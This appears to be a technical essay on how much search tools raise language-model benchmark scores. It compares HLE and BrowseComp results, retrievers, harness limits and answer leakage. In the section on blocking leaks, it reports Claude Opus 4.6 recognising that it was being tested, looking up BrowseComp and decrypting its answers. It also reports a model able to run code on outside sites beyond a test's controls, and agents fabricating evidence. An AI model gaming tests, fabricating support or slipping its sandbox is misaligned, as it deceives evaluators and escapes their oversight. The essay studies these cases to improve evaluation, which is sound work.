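Tools help much less on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3% without tools and 64.7% with them (Anthropic, *System Card*, July 2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% and 65.0% (Anthropic, *System Card*, September 2026).

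Other developers' models show a wider range of gains. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, includes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Claude Opus 4.6. The catalogue page LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's scores for its V4 Pro model. The last column again assumes that h is zero:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Lowest possible g |
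|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
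| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

With tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered at least 19% of the HLE questions it had missed without them, compared with about 84% for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The HLE figure is much less certain because Opus 5 had answered a larger share of questions correctly without tools, and it may have got some of those wrong with tools. If it got 5% of them wrong, the 19% would rise to 26%.

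HLE's design explains much of the difference. A model that misses a SimpleQA question usually lacks one fact that a web page can supply. HLE's organizers screened out such questions, and much of the exam is mathematics. A model that can't find the right argument for a proof will gain little from reading a page about the theorem.

HLE's faulty answer key also lowers g. If, for illustration, 15% of HLE's official answers were wrong and models never matched them, Opus 5 could have gained at most 28.7 points instead of 43.7, and its 8.4-point gain would be 29% of the possible gain. The wrong answers may also be why the best Claude scores with tools stayed between 64% and 65% from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, although the score without tools rose by four points. But the remaining questions could also be too hard for these models, even with a search engine.

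Even the small gains in the table may overstate what search contributed. In Anthropic's tests, "with tools" means web search, a tool for opening pages, and the ability to write and run code. Code lets a model check a calculation or try thousands of cases, which is useful on HLE because so much of it is mathematics. Tools can raise a score a great deal without search. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Fable 5.1 went from 42.6% to 86.2% when Anthropic gave it a computing environment and a tool for cropping images. Separating the effects on HLE would require another run with code but no search.

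Differences of a point or two don't mean much, because even the same model's gain can vary that much. When Anthropic listed Opus 5 again in September, it reported 56.6% without tools and 63.6% with them, a gain of 7.0 points instead of the earlier 8.4. DeepSeek's gain of 17.3 points is too large to dismiss this way. V4 Pro might use tools unusually well, or DeepSeek might have given it better ones, but the company's model card doesn't describe the tools in detail.

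Some recent results include only one of the two scores. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an HLE score of 57.2% with tools but no score without them. Even with tools, Astra scored lower than Fable 5.1 did without them, but that doesn't show whether Astra has less stored knowledge, reasons less well on these questions or benefits less from its tools. Forecasters can't use the figure to track stored knowledge over time.

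### BrowseComp

*DeepDive*, a 2025 paper on training search agents, collects early results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Search barely helped GPT-4o, which answered under 1% of the questions without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 9.9% without browsing, about five times GPT-4o's score with browsing. OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which combined reasoning with long browsing sessions, reached 51.5%.

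For GPT-4o, browsing recovered only about 1% of the misses on BrowseComp, while search recovered most of them on SimpleQA. This is mainly because a SimpleQA question usually contains the words that lead to the right page, and a BrowseComp question usually doesn't. In the example about a conference paper, searching for "Dartmouth" and "University of Pennsylvania" is useless because the paper may not mention where its authors studied as undergraduates. An agent has to list candidate papers, look up each one's authors, drop the papers that don't fit and remember which it has checked.

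Small weaknesses add up over a long task. If a question takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes all ten in only 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. This is a rough estimate because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows how a moderate improvement in each step could raise a model's score from near zero to a high one with the same search engine.

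How much work an agent does also affects its score. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that Deep Research scored from about 10% to 51.5%, depending on how much computation OpenAI allowed it per question. It also reports results for an open-source agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. That agent solved none of 60 BrowseComp questions and an improved version solved six, though both had search tools.

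Developers then trained models to search more persistently. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on artificial questions that required many searches. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, made the model more accurate and more likely to keep searching. It scored 15.3% on BrowseComp, against 2.8% for Search-o1, an earlier open agent of the same size. That was a good result for an open model in September 2025, when most scored below 10%.

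Scores rose quickly after that. *SearchArt* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 at 65.8%, GPT-5.3 at 77.3%, GPT-5.4 at 82.7% and GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.8%, and OpenAI reports 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with published weights that uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, scored 73.2%, well above Deep Research's score a year earlier.

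The harness contributed to these scores. Anthropic let Opus 5 use up to ten million tokens on a question, far more than fits in its context window, so the harness condensed earlier material whenever the context grew too long. In a separate experiment with a pre-release version, ten copies of Opus 5 worked together on each question and scored 93.6%, about three points more than a single copy. They finished nearly six times faster, at a higher cost.

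Closed-book scores also rose, which may reflect more stored knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp questions with neither tools nor written reasoning, and 86.9% with tools, according to *Section 6* of the online summary of Anthropic's results. Some of the 24% may come from leaked answers. Taken at face value, and again assuming that the model still answered every question it had got right without tools, the two scores imply that tools recovered 83% of the misses, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o. Part of that 83% is due to reasoning rather than search, because the closed-book run also lacked written reasoning.

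## Controlling the search tool and excluding leaked answers

When a model can search, its score also depends on the retriever and the harness. A strong model can miss a question because the search engine ranks the right page fiftieth, or because the harness stops it after ten steps. An evaluator comparing how well two models search has to give both the same retriever and limits. If the goal is to choose between finished products, the evaluator should test each one as its customers get it, including its search engine.

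### The live web or a fixed collection

Most users search the live web, and a test about recent events has to use it. But the web changes every day, so nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses it, and search companies don't publish how they rank pages. A fixed collection of documents stays the same for every model and is cheaper to search. It also lets a tester swap the retriever without changing anything else.

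In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a fixed collection of documents for the questions in BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that supported each clue and looking for more pages when evidence was missing. This left 830 of the 1,266 questions. Each has about six supporting documents on average, and about three of those contain the answer.

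A collection of only supporting documents would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added hard negatives, which are pages that look relevant but don't support the answer. For the question about a conference paper whose first author went to Dartmouth, a hard negative might be the biography of another researcher who studied there. To find these pages, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and collected up to 100 Google results for each search. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

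They then tested each model with different retrievers. BM25, a method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can find passages that express the query's idea in different words. With either retriever, each search returned five documents, and the model received the first 512 tokens of each.

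| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Searches per question, BM25 | Searches per question, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
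| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3, the better retriever, added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those four models with BM25 but trailed all of them with Qwen3, so testers who chose different retrievers would have ranked the models differently. Every model in the table also needed fewer searches with Qwen3, which made the runs cheaper.

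GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched the web through Google, ten points lower than with the Qwen3 retriever on the fixed collection. So a BrowseComp-Plus score is a poor estimate of what a model would score on the open web. The collection is small and contains only text, with no interactive pages or videos. To check whether its size affected their conclusions, Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million other web pages. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, but comparisons between retrievers and between agents gave much the same results.

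Labelled documents make another test possible, in which the tester hands over the evidence and the model doesn't have to search at all. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, compared with 14.6% when it searched with BM25. People checked the questions it still missed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them. GPT-4.1 could therefore combine the evidence in nearly every case, and mostly failed to find it. But even a perfect search engine might not get an agent to 93.5%, since the agent would still have to think of the right queries. (A tester can also do the reverse and remove the supporting documents, to see what a model answers without them.)

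A single search finds little of the evidence. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, the top five results contained 14.5% of the supporting documents with the Qwen3 retriever and 1.2% with BM25. GPT-5, which made about 22 searches per question, retrieved 79% of the supporting documents with Qwen3.

Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the collection may favour pages that OpenAI's models find easily. GPT-5 and o3 also answered far more questions without search than the other models did, and Chen and colleagues suspect that BrowseComp questions were in their training data. A fixed collection can't correct for that, but it does make results much easier to reproduce. Anthropic included BrowseComp-Plus in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

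### How much a model may read and search

The harness controls how much of each document a model receives. With the 512-token limit, the answer was missing from the visible text of every relevant document for 13.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy with Qwen3 rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. In another experiment, a second model reordered the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 received the best five, and accuracy rose to 47.1% with almost the same number of searches. Short extracts are still reasonable if the tester has a small budget or the model handles long inputs poorly.

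A limit on steps or reasoning matters at least as much. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about two searches per question and scored 13.4%. It made 14 searches and scored 29.9% at the middle setting, and made 24 and scored 34.6% at the highest. A tight limit fairly measures an assistant that has to reply in seconds. For estimating what a model could do for a patient or malicious user, the limit should be generous, and the best evidence is a series of scores at different limits.

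Long searches also fill the model's context window. The harness then has to either stop the model, delete older material, or replace that material with a summary. A summary lets the search continue, but it may omit a detail the model needs later. Opus 5's ten-million-token BrowseComp runs condensed the context this way, but for Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE, Anthropic set a limit of one million tokens and did not condense it. Readers can easily miss such differences, and developers sometimes misreport them. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which had given a limit of one million tokens for a test that had no limit.

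Several agents can also divide the work on a question. In a table from R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp with one agent and 93.3% with several. Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%, so several agents running the weaker model slightly outscored one agent running the stronger one. Testing with several agents makes sense for a customer who would pay for them, but for comparing models, a single agent is cheaper and leaves fewer settings to match.

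### Answers that leak onto the web

A search agent can sometimes find a benchmark's questions and answers online and copy the answers, which researchers call search-time contamination. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that this material reaches public web pages through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Many benchmarks can also be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Search-time contamination raises the score with search but not the closed-book score, so it makes search look more useful than it is.

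In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happened. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. About 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 2% and 4% of GPQA questions were contaminated. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, saw that the leaked one was different and switched to it.

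The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Since they made up 3.4% of HLE, the effect on the whole exam was about half a point. That is small compared with most gains from search, but it could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

Half a point is probably an underestimate, because Han and colleagues looked for leaks on only one site. In a further test, they limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark came out. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages elsewhere on the web also contained leaked answers. But some newer pages may have contained legitimate evidence, and Perplexity's date filter can misclassify undated pages.

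Evaluators can't tell from a web address alone whether an agent benefited from a leak. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions and examined the text of the pages it opened. When the search results included addresses of dataset or exam sites, the agent did better than usual on four of the sets and worse on the other two. Its accuracy rose sharply only when a page contained both the question and its answer.

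On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found such a page for almost a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of these right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were otherwise equally difficult, leaks added two or three points to its overall score of 87.3%. The agent scored 72.5% without search, so most of the 15-point gain did not come from leaks.

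Wang and colleagues found the largest effect, about four points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This looks too high, because they found a page with the answer for only three of those questions, which together account for only two points. However, their method for detecting leaked answers does miss some.

How often leaks occur depends heavily on the search provider, and a provider that is safe for one benchmark can be the worst choice for another. On 100 questions from MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and answer for 60. Step Deep Research, whose search engine covers mainly Chinese sites, did so for 9, and Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for none. But on a different test whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu's rate was 78%.

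Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score much. Gemini answered 99% of the MedQA questions correctly with search and 97% without it, so it could already answer nearly all of the 60 questions whose answers leaked and can't have gained much from the leaks. Leaks inflate scores more on tests that models find hard, because more of their answers would otherwise be wrong.

### Blocking, reviewing and regrading

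To keep their questions from spreading, some benchmark designers require registration to access the dataset, and some include a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file from training data. Han and colleagues found that neither measure solved the problem. People who had registered for HLE uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed.

Testers therefore have to protect each run themselves. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on HLE with tools, it blocked more than 70 web addresses in both the search tool and the tool for opening pages. The list includes Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, homework-help sites, the journal article about HLE, and individual posts on X. It also includes web archives and a translation service, presumably because these can display a copy of a blocked page.

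Anthropic then had Opus 5 read every transcript and flag any in which the model seemed to have taken an answer from a page about HLE. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. It also let the model open only web addresses that had already appeared in search results or on pages the model had read, because internal testing had shown that a model free to make up addresses could run its own code on outside websites, beyond the controls of the test.

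Marking a leaked answer wrong is simple, but it can be too strict because the model might have found the answer without the leak. Another option is to block the leak and ask again. Anthropic used both methods when it corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6, and the leaks it caught made little difference. In the multi-agent runs, an improved check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the agents got eight right again, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

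A blocklist covers only the leaks that someone has already found. Anthropic has seen Claude Opus 4.6 recognize that it was taking BrowseComp, look up the test and decrypt the answers. According to an online summary of *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, some commercial websites also turned agents' search queries into permanent web addresses, which later agents could come across. The most effective defence was to block every search result that contained any variation of the name "BrowseComp". This would not block a page that repeats a question without naming the benchmark, so people still need to review transcripts. A fixed collection of documents avoids new leaks, but it can still contain old ones if its builders did not keep them out.

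### What to check before comparing two scores

A difference between two scores with search is evidence about the models only if the rest of the set-up was the same, or if someone has measured how much the remaining differences matter. A report should state:

- **Model:** the exact version and its reasoning setting.
- **Questions and grader:** which questions the tester used and what graded the answers. On DRACO, a test of long research reports, a different grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, as Anthropic notes, though the order of the systems stays the same.
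- **Retriever:** the search provider and the dates of the run, or the name and version of the fixed collection and the method that ranks its documents.
- **Tools:** how many results each search returns, how much of each page the model sees, and whether it can also run code.
- **Limits:** the maximum number of steps and tokens, what happens when the context window is full, how many agents work on a question and how many attempts count.
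- **Leaks:** which sites the tester blocked, who or what reviewed the transcripts, how many answers they flagged, and whether the tester reran those questions or marked them wrong.
- **Closed-book score:** the same model's result on the same questions without search.

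## Telling search apart from memory

An agent that answers a question correctly after searching may have already known the answer. On the question about the Dutch goalscorer, one agent might find Wout Weghorst's name in a match report. Another might remember him, search for "Weghorst Argentina 2022" and open the same report to check. Both get the same mark because their answers are correct and rest on the same page, but only the first agent learned the answer by searching.

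In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), Fan and colleagues tried to measure how much the second kind of success contributes to search scores. They ran three experiments on existing tests, then built a new test from facts too recent for the models to remember. Anyone interpreting a search score can repeat the experiments, though some of the results support weaker conclusions than Fan and colleagues draw.

### Step 1: remove the tools

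In the first experiment, models answer a search benchmark's questions with every tool switched off. Fan and colleagues did this with six models on four tests: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE, and GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Pass@4 averaged 38.9% across the 24 model-test pairs and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. On BrowseComp, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without searching.

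*UNIBROWSE* (2026) reports something similar for browsing questions that involve images. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average both without tools (38.6%) and with browsing (63.2%).

With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp at pass@4. It solved 44.5% without tools, so recall could account for at most 44.5 of the 73.0 points, or 61% of the score. At least 17.5 points, or 24% of the score, must come from questions it solved both with and without tools, because the two scores add up to 117.5%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 20.4% to 69.8% with tools, the share solved both ways is between zero and 29%. A tester with the marks for each question can count this overlap directly. Even then, the overlap only shows that the model could have answered from memory, since it may have found the answers independently when it searched.

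Pass@4 inflates the score of a model that guesses. A score of 44.5% could reflect an average accuracy as low as 11.1%, if the model got each credited question right in only one of four attempts. The closed-book instructions also told models to make their best guess when uncertain. Pass@4 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would answer correctly from memory in ordinary use. It is more informative about a search agent, which can think of several candidates and check each one.

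In the closed-book runs, Fan and colleagues turned off written reasoning for DeepSeek V4 Pro but let the Kimi and GLM models reason at length. DeepSeek had the lowest closed-book score on BrowseComp and gained 49.4 points with tools, while MiniMax gained 28.5. If DeepSeek reasoned normally when it had tools, some of that gain came from reasoning rather than the tools.

MiniMax's 44.5% is far above the other models' scores. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, fewer than any other open model in the study, and it doesn't recall unusually many facts elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gives it an accuracy of 25% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model clearly tends to guess, but the closed-book instructions told every model to guess. Its high score may come from having memorized some BrowseComp questions and answers, which had leaked onto the web.

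Fan and colleagues argue that broad knowledge can produce high closed-book scores even without leaks. That is plausible, but removing the tools can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of leaks. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes how to separate them by running the model closed-book on a second test that matches the first in subject and difficulty but is less likely to be in its training data. The difference between the scores estimates how much the model gained by memorizing the first test. For BrowseComp, the second test would need new questions about old facts. If MiniMax scored 20% on them, about 24 of its 44.5 points on BrowseComp would probably come from memorized questions. A score of 44% would mean that it knew many of the relevant facts and hadn't relied on memorized questions.

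The first step takes little work, and developers already use it to filter questions. *SearchArt* trains its search agent only on questions that a baseline model fails in every one of several closed-book attempts.

### Step 2: keep the search tool but remove the evidence

For the second experiment, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection in which people have labelled the documents that support each answer. They deleted all the supporting documents and left the unrelated ones and the hard negatives. The agents could search as usual, but nothing they found could confirm the right answer.

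Every model did worse than it had with no search tool at all. The last column gives the lowest possible lost share, h, on the assumption that search recovered nothing the model had missed:

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Pass@4 with evidence removed | Lowest possible h |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 69% |
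| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 86% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 76% |

On average, the models failed at least three-quarters of the questions they could have answered from memory. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when its searches turned up nothing.

That conclusion doesn't fit the result well, because an agent that relied on its memory would have repeated its closed-book answer, and these agents mostly didn't. A careful researcher might also drop an answer that no document supports.

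The instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a best guess, while the default prompt for search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. When unsure, a model that followed both would guess in the first run and withhold its answer in the second. Fan and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so their results don't distinguish withheld answers from wrong ones.

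The altered collection also hinders an agent more than an ordinary failed search does. On the open web, an agent with the right candidate in mind can usually confirm at least some of the clues. In the altered collection it could confirm none, and the hard negatives made wrong candidates look promising. By comparison, a single irrelevant passage lowered the score of Gu and colleagues' small model by only about three points. Agents may also invent support when they find none. *SOAR* (2026) reports that search agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning often fabricate evidence when the retrieved text doesn't settle the question.

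A tester who repeats this step should give the model the same instructions about guessing in both runs and count abstentions separately. A third run, with only unrelated documents in the collection, would show how much of the fall comes from the misleading ones.

### Step 3: trace where each query came from

In the third experiment, Fan and colleagues traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared, either in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When an agent retrieved a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, with rates from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

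These figures are weaker evidence of guessing than they seem. In the football example, the model added "quarter-final" to its first query from memory. This is useful background knowledge that doesn't assume a particular answer, but a count with only two categories could group it with "Weghorst Argentina 2022". The low rate of use is also partly due to repetition across documents. Each BrowseComp-Plus question has about six supporting documents, so an agent can ignore several and still answer correctly.

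*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces where agents' information came from by turning 1,350 searches by five agents into graphs. Each graph links every query to the earlier results it drew on, and the final answer to the queries that support it. Anything that came from neither the question nor a retrieved page counts as prior knowledge. The paper then uses features of the graph to predict whether the answer was correct.

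Sang and colleagues could better predict whether a run was correct when they counted prior knowledge only in the steps that led to the answer, rather than anywhere in the search. They measured their predictions by the chance that a correct run gets a better score than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. This was 0.840 against 0.777 on one set of questions, and 0.856 against 0.769 on another. A remembered fact in an abandoned query does little harm, so a tester should record both where each query came from and whether the agent later confirmed what it had remembered.

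### A test built from recent facts

A more direct way to rule out recall is to ask about things that happened after the model's training. Fan and colleagues wrote LiveBrowseComp for this purpose. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the test.

They started from six databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, all of which constantly add new records. They removed famous events, because a model might learn about those soon after they happen. They also removed answers that could still change, such as a film's total box-office revenue. The filters cut about 459,000 news articles to about 1,000.

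Human annotators then turned the remaining events into questions. To qualify, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. One sample question describes an art film about diaspora whose director also played the lead. Its only clue about one production company is that the company shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

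Other people checked every question in three ways:

- They followed the annotator's evidence from page to page, and looked for other answers that would also fit. Four models with search tools supplied the alternative candidates.
- Three people tried to solve the question, and it was out if any of them managed it within 30 minutes.
- They searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected the question if they found substitutes for all of them.

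Only a clue in the question has to be recent, so the answer can be older. In one sample question, a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 leads to an older vulnerability in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year 2020. Even so, every model scored below 2% without tools, so recall of the answers contributed almost nothing.

### How far the scores fell

With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. These are avg@4 scores, and all the models used the same tools and limits:

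| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
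| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall as 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match the paper's results. Two DeepSeek models fell by less than 25 points, and no model fell by more than 35.8. The average fall was 28.6.

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of recall, arguing that the new test is no harder for people. A separate group of annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. But the paper doesn't report how many questions they tried. If they tried 100 from each test, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The new test could also be harder for agents even if it is equally hard for people. Pages about obscure recent events may have fewer copies online, and all the agents depended on one search service, which may have indexed those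 pages poorly.

The models that answered most from memory did not clearly fall furthest, as they should have if recall explained most of the fall. MiniMax M2.5 had about twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.0 but fell by only two points more, and GLM 5.1 fell further than either. Recall probably accounts for some of the difference between the tests, but these results can't show how much.

The models' ranking also changed. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, which both use older facts, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. They conclude that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict how well models search for new facts.

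Eleven models are too few to support that. Rough 95% intervals are 0.56 to 0.97 for the first correlation and 0.25 to 0.93 for the second, so the true values could easily be the same. Recalculating the second correlation from the published scores in the table gives 0.77, slightly above the reported figure. Leaving out DeepSeek v3.2 raises it to 0.92, so this one model accounts for most of the apparent change. It also accounts for the paper's finding that the gap between the best and worst open models shrank from 16.6 points to 10.3. Without DeepSeek v3.2, the gap grew from 9.0 to 10.3.

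The scores are also out of date for the best agents. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) lists BrowseComp scores from about 88% to 94%. Some of the difference comes from the harness, because Fan and colleagues did not condense or delete old material when the context window filled up. Their 72.1% for GPT 5.4 is about ten points below its published score.

### A second test of the same kind

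In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test with much less human work. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 searched the web for facts from 2026 and combined them into 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. People reviewed half of the questions, and 87.8% passed every check, so roughly one in eight may be faulty.

The broad result was the same. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without them. But DeepSeek V3.2, which had held up well on LiveBrowseComp, scored only 23.0%, down from 51.4% on BrowseComp. It trailed GLM 5.0 by 16 points after beating it by nine on LiveBrowseComp. Its good result on LiveBrowseComp is therefore weak evidence of how well it answers questions about recent facts in general.

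One reason may be that LiveBrowseComp allowed 250 steps and EvoBrowseComp only 40 tool calls. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded the 40-call limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower setting. EvoBrowseComp also seems to be harder for people, who solved 22% of a sample of its questions within two hours.

Wang and colleagues also compared four Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. Without tools, all of them scored below 3% on the English questions. With tools, the smallest (27 billion parameters) scored 25.0% and the largest (397 billion) scored 42.0%. The largest model was much better at finding answers it couldn't give without tools. It may still have had more background knowledge to use for writing queries, and a closed-book score on the final answers can't measure that knowledge.

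Tests like these become less useful as models train on later text, so testers need to repeat the closed-book run with every new model. Wang and colleagues plan to do this once a year, replacing the questions that most leading models can answer without tools with new ones. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) generates its questions automatically from recent news articles, which makes regular updates easier.

### Is it a fault to guess first?

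BrowseComp's questions are hard to answer but easy to verify, so guessing an answer from memory and then searching to check it works well. This is a flaw in a test of search, because a model that knows more can score well without finding as much. For a user, it is a quick way to get a correct, verified answer.

Guessing works best when the agent is willing to give up a guess. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured how often agents on BrowseComp searched for a specific candidate answer and how often they changed direction. Agents succeeded 25% of the time when they pursued specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% of the time when they changed direction often but had no specific candidates. Runs that combined the two habits had the highest success rate.

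Zhou and colleagues then built a system that proposes up to five candidates or directions at the start, searches each one separately and compares the evidence. It has only the question and its own memory when it makes these proposals, so it is designed to guess and then check. On BrowseComp-ZH, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 51.2% to 66.1%. Running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer gave 64.7%, but took more tool calls. With Kimi K2.5, the five runs made about 205 tool calls per question, compared with about 133 for the new system.

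An agent that sticks to its guess can waste the whole search. In one run that Sang and colleagues examined, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them even after retrieving pages that contradicted the question.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SciExplore*, observed the same habit in searches of scientific databases. Human experts usually narrow a search with filters, while the models often named a candidate from memory and looked for confirmation. Tang and colleagues suggest that search sometimes made this worse, because GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on the database tasks with search than without it. However, each model got only one fewer of the 39 tasks right with search.

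Some searches can't succeed without a guess about what to look for. *Keep It InMind* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that stores facts about its user and receives a request involving lilies. The relevant fact is that the user has a cat, but a search for "lilies" won't find it. The assistant has to recall that lilies are poisonous to cats and then check whether the user has one. It could just as easily check for birds or toddlers and miss the cat, so this safeguard is unreliable.

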